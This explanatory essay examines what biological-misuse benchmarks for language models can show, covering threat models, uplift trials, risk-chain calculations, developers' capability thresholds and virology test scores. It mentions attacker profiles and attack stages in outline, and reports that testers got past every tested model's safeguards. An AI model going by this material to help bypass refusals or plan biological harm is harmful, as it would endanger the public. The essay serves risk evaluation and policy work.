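# What benchmarks can and cannot establish about the biological-misuse threat from large language models

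## What biological-misuse benchmarks are and what they are used to decide

Large language models, the computer programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous body of text and write replies to what users type. A model that helps a student revise cell biology might also help someone who wants to make people ill on purpose. A biological-misuse benchmark is a standardised test, with fixed tasks and marking, that developers and governments give to a model to estimate how much it could help such a person. Developers consider the scores when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and governments consider them when deciding how worried to be.

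An attack would involve a long sequence of steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, divides the process into ideation, design, acquisition of materials, building, release and amplification of the effects. Help with one stage is of little use to a person who gets stuck at the next. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding information is an early step, and that no one is harmed until someone with equipment, materials and training has carried out the rest.

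So a test result means little without a *threat model*, a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. The attacker might be a lone person with no training trying to produce a known virus in a rented room, or a trained virologist using a university laboratory to make a virus more dangerous. A chatbot that closes gaps in the untrained person's knowledge might be of little use to the virologist. Either attacker would need many separate abilities, called *sub-capabilities*, such as finding information, planning, and troubleshooting (working out why a procedure failed). In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai explains that his organisation, the non-profit SecureBio, aims for each test to measure one capability and for a suite of tests to cover what a given route of attack requires.

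### Why testers use proxies

The most direct way to measure the threat would be to give a model to people who want to cause an epidemic and count how many succeed, but no one can run that experiment. A milder version, in which supervised volunteers make a dangerous pathogen and then destroy it, would still create the pathogen and give the volunteers practice in making it.

Testers therefore use a *proxy*, a safe, measurable task that stands in for the harmful one. It might be an exam question about why a cell culture died, a written plan that specialists mark, or a laboratory exercise with a harmless organism. The exam question and the plan are *in silico* (computer-based) work, while the exercise is *wet lab* work, which is hands-on and uses living or chemical material.

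A proxy may measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. The written part of a driving test has good construct validity as a measure of whether someone knows the road signs, but poor construct validity as a measure of whether they can park. Biological benchmarks have the same problem. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ("evals" is short for evaluations) largely defends benchmarks, but concedes that a multiple-choice test on textbook biology gives no clear signal about the ability to coach someone through real laboratory work, and that the link between scores and potential for harm is poorly understood. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit that convenes evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, goes further in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*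 (2026), stating that none of the existing kinds of evaluation directly measures biological risk.

Much of the doubt is about *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down. An experienced cook can tell from the feel of a dough that it needs more water, but could not easily turn that into a recipe. Some tacit knowledge is somatic, meaning physical skill learned by doing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a news article from February 2026, gives the example of drawing up exactly 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it, which textbooks can't teach. Language models may be able to supply more of the non-somatic part than people assumed. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that humans call some knowledge "tacit" only because no one person can hold all the scattered pieces of it without years of practice, whereas a model can. If he is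 right, a written test can measure some of what used to count as bench experience, though still not physical skill.

### Four kinds of test

Suppose the sub-capability of interest is troubleshooting. There are at least four ways to investigate it, and they answer different questions.

A benchmark might consist of two hundred written cases of failed experiments with agreed answers. Testers put every case to the model and count the correct replies, usually by machine. The test is easy to repeat, and its results are easy to compare between models. To interpret the score, testers often give the same questions to human specialists, whose score under stated conditions is the *expert baseline*. This baseline can be surprisingly low. PhD-level specialists scored 38% on the biology questions that the UK's AI Security Institute uses, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. As models improve,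 a benchmark can reach *saturation*, which means that models score so high that it no longer separates them, just as a primary-school arithmetic paper can't show which of two mathematicians is better.

In a red-team exercise, a specialist tries to get dangerous help from the model, following up on good answers and changing approach after bad ones. The Frontier Model Forum treats this back-and-forth as the main difference from a benchmark. A red-teamer can find something that no question-writer thought to ask about, but two red-teamers may find different things, and the outcome depends partly on their skill.

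Researchers run uplift studies to find out what happens when an ordinary person uses the model, which neither of these methods shows. They randomly assign people to two groups and set both the same task. One group gets the model, and the other gets only what it would have had anyway, such as an internet search engine. *Uplift* is how much better people do with a model than comparable people do without it. If 30 of 100 people with the model find the fault in the experiment, and 20 of 100 without it do, the uplift is ten percentage points. Many of these studies recruit *novices*, participants with little or no laboratory experience, but researchers set the cutoff separately for each study, so a novice could be an accountant in one and a biology undergraduate in another.

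People also use "uplift" more loosely. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, an article about a set of 600 chemistry questions, defines it as the assistance a model gives beyond what the user already knows. However, the results Scale AI reported there were accuracy rates for about 30 models, with no comparison between groups of people. Readers who see the word should therefore check whether the study measured people's performance.

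The fourth kind is the refusal test, a type of safeguard evaluation that checks whether the model declines to help. Good refusal tests also include harmless requests, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has 61 tasks of the kind found in legitimate research and 46 fictional high-risk tasks, in which the hazard is in the attached data and becomes apparent only when the model analyses the files.

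A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, and the answers it then extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Testers who want to measure capability therefore prefer a version of the model without its safeguards.

Even without safeguards, a model may score below its full ability if testers run it without web search or on a low effort setting. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out that ability. NTI points out that switching a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its score, and that evaluators don't always report which setting they used.

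Elicitation matters most when someone wants to use a low score as reassurance. Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is *rule-out* evidence, and evidence that it has one is *rule-in* evidence. If a model fails every troubleshooting case after testers have tried hard to help it succeed, that is some reason to think it could not guide a beginner through a failed experiment. If the testers did not try hard, they may have missed an ability the model has. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is a much worse error than wrongly restricting a harmless one, since the first could end in catastrophe while the second mostly inconveniences users.

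Uplift studies are expensive, slow and ethically constrained, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents another refusal test. SecureBio puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that of an uplift study with enough participants to give a clear answer at millions. The SecureBio author expects researchers to manage perhaps one such laboratory study a year, which is too few to cover every new model when models come out every few months. He compares benchmarks to the test-tube stage of drug development, a compromise between pure theorising and a full clinical trial. The comparison is fair, but it also shows a weakness of benchmarks. Many drugs that work in the test tube fail in patients, and drug developers learn this by going on to run the trials.

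### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all evaluate their frontier models for biological uplift, and some developers tie the results to a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A company might commit, for example, to monitor users' biology questions more closely once a model can reliably help a novice through a hard laboratory procedure. Smaller developers also test their models. Reflection compared novices who planned with its own model against novices who planned with a rival model already on the market. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the result as one input to Reflection's release decision rather than a standalone measure of real-world capability. The comparison tests what the release would add to what the rival model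 already made possible, which is a narrower question than whether Reflection's model is dangerous.

Government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems since late 2023, using methods that range from automatically marked questions to studies of people in laboratories. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards.

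The public can see little of that American work. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Later the same month, the centre did ask for public comment on a draft about how to evaluate uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). But for now, anyone outside government who wants to know how a particular model performed must rely mostly on the developers, the British institute and a few independent organisations.

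SecureBio is the most prominent of these in biology. It writes benchmarks, tests some models before release, and keeps a public dashboard of scores covering nine companies and more than three years. It sometimes takes money from the developers whose models it assesses. Its stated policy is to disclose this funding, accept none that depends on the results, and keep control of its analysis. RAND, a policy research institute, has a team of biologists, AI engineers and policy analysts working on the same problem. The field is small, and the same people and tests turn up repeatedly. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on biosecurity strategy, previously worked at NIST, where she built up the US government's capacity to evaluate models, as she explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

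Benchmark results inform decisions about whether to release a model and, according to NTI, about safeguards, conditions of access, monitoring and deployment. A worrying result might lead a company to release a model with stricter filters, or to limit its biology features to vetted researchers. In government, results inform arguments about regulation and about how much to spend on non-AI defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

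### From chatbot demonstrations to specialist-level scores

The public argument began in 2023 with demonstrations. Peppin and colleagues describe one in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to see how far they could get in planning a biological attack. The researchers who ran it concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", but they had not checked what the same students could have found with a search engine. OpenAI also had specialists red-team GPT-4 for biological risks that year.

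Studies with a comparison group followed in 2024. RAND had 45 people draw up plans, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in quality. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people and also found no statistically significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues, reviewing models that are now several generations old, concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular alarm, but allowed that future models might be different.

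Models improved quickly on biology tests. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, they overtook PhD-level specialists at the start of 2024, and by the end of 2025 the best of them beat the expert baseline by up to 60%. In spring 2025, an OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a SecureBio test of laboratory troubleshooting, which surprised the people who wrote it. These results made it much harder to argue that models only know what Google knows, which had been a reasonable objection in 2023. Yet in a trial released in early 2026, in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks, those with a mid-2025 model did not do significantly better than those with the internet alone.

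People in the field draw different lessons from this. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds no strong evidence in the existing tests that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the tests can show little either way. SecureBio replies to critics of this general kind that anyone who dismisses benchmarks wholesale is demanding better evidence than the field can produce at the speed models appear. Both could be right, because a test can be the best one available and still fail to support the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. A company or government that gets a new score needs to know which inferences from that score to a threat are sound.

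## Stating the threat claim a test should bear on

A claim about threat can be too vague for any test to bear on it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a meeting of technical and policy experts where several participants said that language models can make biological knowledge and problem-solving available to a wider range of users, possibly including malicious ones. That is probably true, but it is hard to think of a test result that would count against it. A model that explains cell culture to a schoolchild confirms it, and a model that fails a hard virology exam doesn't refute it, because the model may still have helped someone with another task.

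A trial could disprove the claim that people with a science degree but no laboratory experience are at least ten percentage points more likely to complete a specified laboratory procedure within eight weeks with this model than with only internet search. The claim includes an actor, an outcome and an alternative. It also includes a stage if the procedure stands in for building a pathogen.

The choice of actor matters because attackers differ greatly in what they lack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research non-profit GovAI, sorts them by skill and money. At one end are one to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree, a basic home set-up and a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. At the other is a world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities and up to $10 billion. Righetti studies groups of five or fewer who take no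 orders from a state or terrorist organisation, partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference.

He counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if a transmissible pathogen causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. His central claim is that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such a small group would rise from an estimated 0.15% to about 1% if a model met two conditions and nobody added safeguards. A randomised trial would have to find that the model enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus of a stated complexity, and a panel of experts would have to judge that the attack plans it helps to write are satisfactory. The 90% ranges around the two estimates are very wide (0.02% to 1.4%, and 0.15% to 13%), but someone who disagrees with him can point to the number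 they dispute.

Naming the stage of an attack that a threat claim concerns helps keep readers from treating a good score on one stage as evidence about the others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ties 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology mainly to the ideation and design phases. On that reading, even a perfect score would not show whether a model could help someone build or release a biological weapon.

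The claim should also specify the alternative, meaning whatever the person would have used without the model. Peppin and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the increase over existing tools, but those tools could be a search engine, textbooks or last year's model, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose each of five successive models makes novices three percentage points more likely to finish a task than the previous model did. A developer comparing each release with the one before it would see only a three-point increase each time, yet novices using the fifth model would be fifteen points more likely to finish than they were before the first. A developer deciding about one release may reasonably compare it with the previous one, but a government asking how much the threat has grown needs to compare it with the original starting point.

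### The risk-chain model

Stages matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple mathematical model of this to ask whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few people with many. Peppin and colleagues list the stages as forming a malicious or misguided intention, having a biological idea, turning the idea into data such as a genome, turning the data into something living, culturing and testing it, and releasing it.

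Each actor in the model has a level of "power". The chance of getting through a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for weak actors to near one for strong ones, with a steep climb in between. Power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. The steps are independent, so an actor's chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step.

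As a toy example, suppose that a weak actor has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each step, a strong actor has a 0.9 chance, and there are a thousand weak actors for every strong one. With six steps, a weak actor succeeds one time in a million and the strong actor about half the time, so the thousand weak actors together are far less dangerous than the strong one. With two steps, each weak actor succeeds one time in a hundred, so a thousand of them produce about ten successes, against fewer than one from the strong actor. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern. The likely perpetrator is a powerful actor when the chain is long, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. They also find, according to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, that when the steps are unequally hard, the hardest one most limits what an actor can achieve.

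Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's stages helps readers interpret test results. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has a 0.5 chance of producing a workable plan, 0.2 of acquiring the materials, 0.1 of building the pathogen and 0.3 of releasing it effectively. The chance of getting through all four stages is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or three in a thousand.

If a language model makes the attacker's planning perfect, the first number rises from 0.5 to 1 and the total doubles to 0.006. No planning assistant could raise this attacker's total further. If the model instead gives no help with planning but raises the chance of building the pathogen from 0.1 to 0.4, the total quadruples to 0.012, even though the attacker would still fail at that stage more often than not.

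The room for improvement at each stage of an attack depends on how likely the attacker was to fail there without help. A high score on a test of planning could therefore matter less than a mediocre score on a test of building. The likelihood of failure at each stage varies between attackers, which is another reason to specify the attacker before choosing the test.

### What the multiplication assumes

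The calculation covers one attacker making one attempt. If the attacker makes ten independent attempts at the whole chain, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^10, or about 3%. More realistically, the attacker might repeat only the stage that failed. Five independent tries at building, each with a 0.1 chance of success, give a 0.41 chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9^5). That is slightly higher than the chance with the language model in the example above, so an attacker who tries repeatedly without a model could do as well as one who tries once with a good model.

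But the attempts may not be independent. A beginner who fails because they misunderstood a step will probably fail the same way the next time, so five attempts give them little more chance of success than one. Advice on what went wrong could be very valuable because it would make the later attempts different from the first. A test that allows only one attempt would not measure this benefit.

The stages may not be independent either. Suppose the 0.1 for building is an average over specialists, who make up one in ten attackers and always succeed, and beginners, who never do. Suppose also that specialists always succeed at release, while beginners would succeed just often enough to bring the average there to 0.3. The chance for an attacker picked at random is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01, more than three times the original figure. The original figure was too low because it used 0.3 for the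 last stage, but only specialists reach that stage, and they always succeed at it. A model that helped only beginners, and only with release, would not raise the chance of success, since no beginner has anything to release.

Righetti deals with this problem by splitting the population into types. His model has about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a science or engineering degree and 200 million others. He guesses that a capable AI coach would raise the share who could make a virus in a laboratory from 20% to 40% in the first group, from 1% to 11% in the second and from 0.1% to 1% in the third. Most of the added danger in his model comes from the second group, and a single average would hide this.

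Another kind of correlation comes from the language model itself. A model that is good at troubleshooting is probably also good at planning and finding suppliers, so one release may improve several stages at once. If it doubled the chance at every stage of the invented example, the total would rise sixteenfold, from 0.003 to 0.048, but no single test result in a suite would look alarming. The experts whom Righetti interviewed made a similar point using stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice stops some attacks and removing two can do much more harm than removing one.

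The chain also leaves out how many people try. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, point out that access to a model could make people more confident of success and so more willing to try. Righetti allows for this by assuming that science graduates and members of the general public, but not people with doctorates, would try twice as often. A capability test can't check that assumption because the assumption is about motives.

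### Two physical bottlenecks

Many sceptics think the tests leave out the stages where an attacker is most likely to fail. In its 2025 review of eight companies' tests, Epoch AI sets out two versions of this objection.

The first is about somatic tacit knowledge, or physical skill. Neither multiple-choice questions nor studies in which participants write plans measure it. A model might explain a technique perfectly to someone who then gets it wrong repeatedly. The second is about infrastructure. Epoch AI quotes virologists who say that making a synthetic virus takes a well-equipped molecular virology laboratory, which is expensive to set up and run and hard to acquire unnoticed. At best, a written test checks whether a model can explain how someone might get access to such a laboratory, not whether that person could actually get it.

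These doubts predate chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) classes as a myth the idea that the growth of amateur biology could supply terrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment. A 2008 article it discusses describes a hypothetical world where almost anyone could create new organisms in a garage. That history is a good reason to be wary of predictions that biology is about to become easy. But it doesn't settle the question about language models, because the earlier worry was largely about commercial kits and wider training, and a kit, unlike a language model, can't answer a beginner's questions when an experiment goes wrong.

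Epoch AI reports replies to both objections. Expert virologists do not seem to regard somatic skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Not all tacit knowledge is somatic, so high scores on written troubleshooting should still worry people who see tacit knowledge in general as the barrier. As for infrastructure, quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories, legally or not, and some people who worry about AI doubt that such laboratories are necessary.

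The reply about existing access is weaker than it looks because it concerns a different actor. Most people who can walk into a virology laboratory have some training in virology, so they have less to learn from a model. Anyone who uses this reply should therefore test the model with trained people rather than rely on studies of novices. The number of such people is also unclear. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti gives a range of 23,000 to 405,000 for the number who could make a virus and avoid being stopped, without any help from AI.

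The risk-chain model also shows the limits of the objections. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting into a suitable laboratory, and no chatbot can change that. The attacker's overall chance of success is then ten times lower, with or without a chatbot. If a chatbot triples the combined chance of success at the other stages, it still triples the overall chance. The objection therefore shows that the threat may be small in absolute terms, not that the chatbot adds nothing to it. It is decisive only if the attacker's chance at the physical stage is close to zero, because tripling the overall chance would then still leave it close to zero. That may be true of an untrained person working alone at home. Written tests can't settle the question, and Epoch AI concludes that answering the sceptics will probably take trials in which people do physical laboratory work.

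### How companies word their thresholds

Capability thresholds are threat claims that carry consequences. The table gives the actor and the outcome in five of them. The OpenAI wording comes from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Anthropic wording from its 2026 system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), and the Google DeepMind wording from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

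| Threshold | Actor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creates a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all if the model operates the equipment | The expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the whole engineering cycle for a regulated or new one |
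| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons of a known kind that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Create or obtain, and deploy, new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level for uplift | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

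High and CB-1 are about spreading abilities that experts already have, while Critical and CB-2 are mainly about enabling experts to do something new. A benchmark on established laboratory methods bears on the first pair and only weakly on the second. Other developers make the same division. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, quotes the threshold of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. A model would cross it by enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or by making it easier to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.

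The thresholds also differ in which tests are relevant to them. Suppose a good trial shows that a model helps science graduates complete a realistic stand-in for building a known pathogen. That result would bear on almost all of OpenAI's High threshold, which ends at creating the threat, but on only part of Anthropic's CB-1, which also includes deployment. Google DeepMind's level concerns expected harm, which depends on the whole chain and its consequences, so the company would also need estimates of how many people would try and how much harm they would do.

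OpenAI's "novice" has some technical background, so a trial in which complete beginners got no help from the model would not rule out its reaching the High threshold. A biology graduate might get more out of the same answers. OpenAI also measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline stays fixed as new models come out, small gains from one model to the next still add up. The drawback is that a model could be over the threshold even if it added nothing to what is already on the market.

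None of these definitions includes a number. OpenAI's definition requires "meaningful" help and Anthropic's requires "significant" help, so careful readers of the same trial could disagree about whether it qualifies. Righetti's figure of ten percentage points is one possible number, but it is also a judgement. The vagueness matters most when the evidence is mixed. In 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed an earlier version of CB-1, though it did not claim to have shown that the model had done so.

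### Deriving questions from a threat model

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues started from the threat, whereas test-writers often collect many hard biology questions first and ask afterwards what the score means. They describe a bacterial attack at four increasingly specific levels: 9 categories of activity, divided into 27 elements, 117 tasks and 1,361 queries, which are questions an attacker might want to answer. The categories run from the decision to seek a biological weapon through acquisition and production to delivery and staying hidden. One task is to identify weapons that suit an organisation's goals and abilities, and a sample query is which weapons of mass destruction terrorist groups have historically favoured.

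Ten biosecurity specialists helped draw up the categories, elements and tasks. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote 2,991 queries, so that some would resemble what a less capable attacker might ask. The researchers removed duplicates, queries that were easy to answer without AI, and general terrorism questions not specific to biology. They kept queries about operational matters such as avoiding detection, which they think existing benchmarks neglect.

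They call the result a "schema" because they came to think "chain" was misleading. An attacker may go back to an earlier step after a failure, or take a different route to the same material. This is a fair criticism of the simple multiplication above. If there are two ways to acquire something, blocking one doesn't reduce the chance of success at that stage to zero, and a model that helps with only one may add little for someone who already had the other.

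In a later paper with the same main title, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of the finished benchmark, which has 1,010 open-ended prompts. Fifteen specialists graded one model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. The researchers had kept prompts that ordinary search tools could not easily answer, so a good answer suggests that the model offers something those tools don't. They call this "uplift" in the looser sense, since they compare the model with another information tool.

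Because every prompt traces back to a task, a tester can see which tasks a model is strong at as well as how strong it is overall. Ackerman and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions, split into ten equal groups. One gets 4 right in every group, for a total of 40. The other gets everything right in five groups and nothing right in the rest, for a total of 50. If the groups were stages and an attacker needed the model's help at all of them, the first model would be more useful to the attacker despite its lower score.

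The scheme is limited by what its designers could foresee, and a real attacker might think of a route they missed. As far as they know, nobody involved has planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases and their own expertise. The scheme covers only bacteria and does not consider models connected to automated laboratories or specialised biological software. Its designers say that a benchmark is not enough to identify the risk and that developers should combine it with red-teaming.

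## Reading scores on question-and-answer benchmarks

Most of the scores that developers publish come from tests less closely related to an attack than the one Ackerman and colleagues designed. When Epoch AI reviewed company reports in mid-2025, automatically marked question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three that appeared most often were the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The same percentage can mean different things on different tests. A score of 60% would be poor on WMDP but higher than any human specialist has scored on VCT.

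### WMDP and hazardous facts

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test for *unlearning*, which means altering a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. The paper describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, including 1,520 on biology. The version that Epoch AI reviewed has 1,273 biology questions.

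Academics and technical consultants drew up threat models, then wrote questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but not dangerous itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two further specialists judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive to publish. The dataset cost more than $200,000 to develop.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* ties the biology questions mainly to the ideation and design of a weapon, but Li and colleagues also meant them to cover building and testing. They added little about release because they did not want to publish anything useful on it. Any public test of dangerous knowledge has this problem, since its writers have to leave out what worries them most.

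WMDP's developers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then tested whether the published questions could stand in for them. Two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that a model's WMDP score predicts how much it knows about more hazardous material. But both sets use the same four-option format, so the result doesn't show that the score predicts anything beyond performance on questions of this kind.

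To score a model, the tester gives it a question with four options and records the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model can recall a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology questions in 2024, which on this assumption means it could recall about 75% of the answers. A score of 30% would mean it could recall only about 7%. The correction is crude, because a model that can't recall an answer can often rule out two of the options and will then be right half the time, whereas someone planning an attack would have no list of options to choose from.

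WMDP tests factual knowledge. One sample question asks which of four mutations often arises as a particular virus adapts to growing in cell culture. Epoch AI thinks many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than a real laboratory task. Li and colleagues did not publish a human baseline, but a later RAND study did.

The unlearning experiments also show how hard it is to separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary virology. The researchers' method cut Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, barely better than guessing, while its score on a broad academic exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, its score on that exam's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. The method may have been imprecise, and the researchers say it removed too much. Another possible explanation is that WMDP largely measures how much virology a model knows, in which case any model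 good at virology will score well on it.

### LAB-Bench and planted errors

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, wrote LAB-Bench to find out whether models could be useful assistants to biologists. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in several sections. Developers usually report scores on four sections, which cover interpreting figures, working with DNA and protein sequences, planning how to copy genes, and laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA). FutureHouse also published human experts' scores for comparison.

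ProtocolQA comes closest to testing troubleshooting. Its question-writers introduced errors into published protocols and asked the model to find them. Epoch AI cautions that it is unclear how well these invented errors resemble the ones people make, and that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The second doubt is only partly right. A beginner who has the correct protocol can still depart from it without noticing, and will then need help working out which departure spoiled the experiment. But the model would have to find the mistake from the beginner's own account of what they did, which might omit it, whereas ProtocolQA always includes the mistake in the text.

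LAB-Bench covers general biology and was not designed to measure dangerous abilities. A high score is evidence that a model could help with ordinary laboratory work. This is relevant to misuse because much of the work in an attack would also be ordinary, but the score doesn't show whether the model knows the methods specific to dangerous viruses.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio designed VCT to fill that gap. It covers practical methods for isolating, growing and genetically altering viruses, and concentrates on those that could serve both medicine and misuse. The question-writers left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

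According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. The team recruited many of them at a virology conference because the project was easier to explain there than in a cold email. After review, editing and trials on non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 of which include an image. The aim was to write questions whose answers nobody could find online.

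To set the baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions in their own specialties and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. In the recommended format, each question comes with several statements and the respondent has to pick out all the correct ones, so an expert can judge most statements correctly and still score low. For example, an expert who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74^5), if the judgements are independent. The format also makes guessing nearly useless, since there are 32 ways to mark five statements true or false. The writers had also selected questions that were hard to look up, so the internet helped the experts less than it would with an everyday problem.

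The table gives scores in this format. The o1 and o3 scores are from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The GPT-5.5 score is from SecureBio's April 2026 test of a pre-release version. The last score is from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent.

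| Respondent | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% on average |
| OpenAI o1 | 35% |
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | 44% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | About 54% |

o3 beat 94% of the experts. GPT-5.5 beat all of them, which among the models SecureBio had tested only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before.

The last two scores in the table are too close to show reliably which model is better. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times and gives a margin of ±0.3 points for GPT-5.5, but that margin appears to cover only the variation between runs. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. If the 322 questions are a random sample of all the troubleshooting questions that virologists might have written, the standard error of a 52% score is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or nearly three points. Comparing two models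 on the same questions removes some of that error, but a two-point gap could still easily disappear with a different set of questions.

SecureBio often gives each specialist only part of a test, so each comparison behind a model's percentile may depend on a few questions. On World Class Bio, another of its benchmarks, GPT-5.5 beat every specialist except one, who had answered two questions in their field. A percentile also leaves out the size of the lead, so a model one point ahead of every virologist would have the same percentile as one thirty points ahead.

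Epoch AI considers VCT by far the most informative of the three benchmarks about real-world risk, because it tests practical know-how relevant to making animal viruses. That seems right, at least for viral threats. VCT has little bearing on bacterial threats, or on whether an attacker could acquire materials or avoid detection.

### How the format changes the result

In OpenAI's report on o3, the model appeared to be no better at virology than its predecessor, o1. Reed and colleagues traced this to the answer format. OpenAI had used a version of VCT in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both models scored 59%. When SecureBio had the models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored nine points higher than o1.

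Reed and colleagues think both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. The format may not explain the whole discrepancy, because OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. Still, anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have missed a substantial improvement in the ability the test measures.

The mismatch also makes comparisons with people misleading. The virologists' 22.1% comes from the harder format, so setting it beside o3's 59% makes the model's lead look much larger than it is. Google DeepMind also used the easier format for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its report gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added human scores to the company's six chemical and biological results. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, though the VCT comparison still mixed the two formats.

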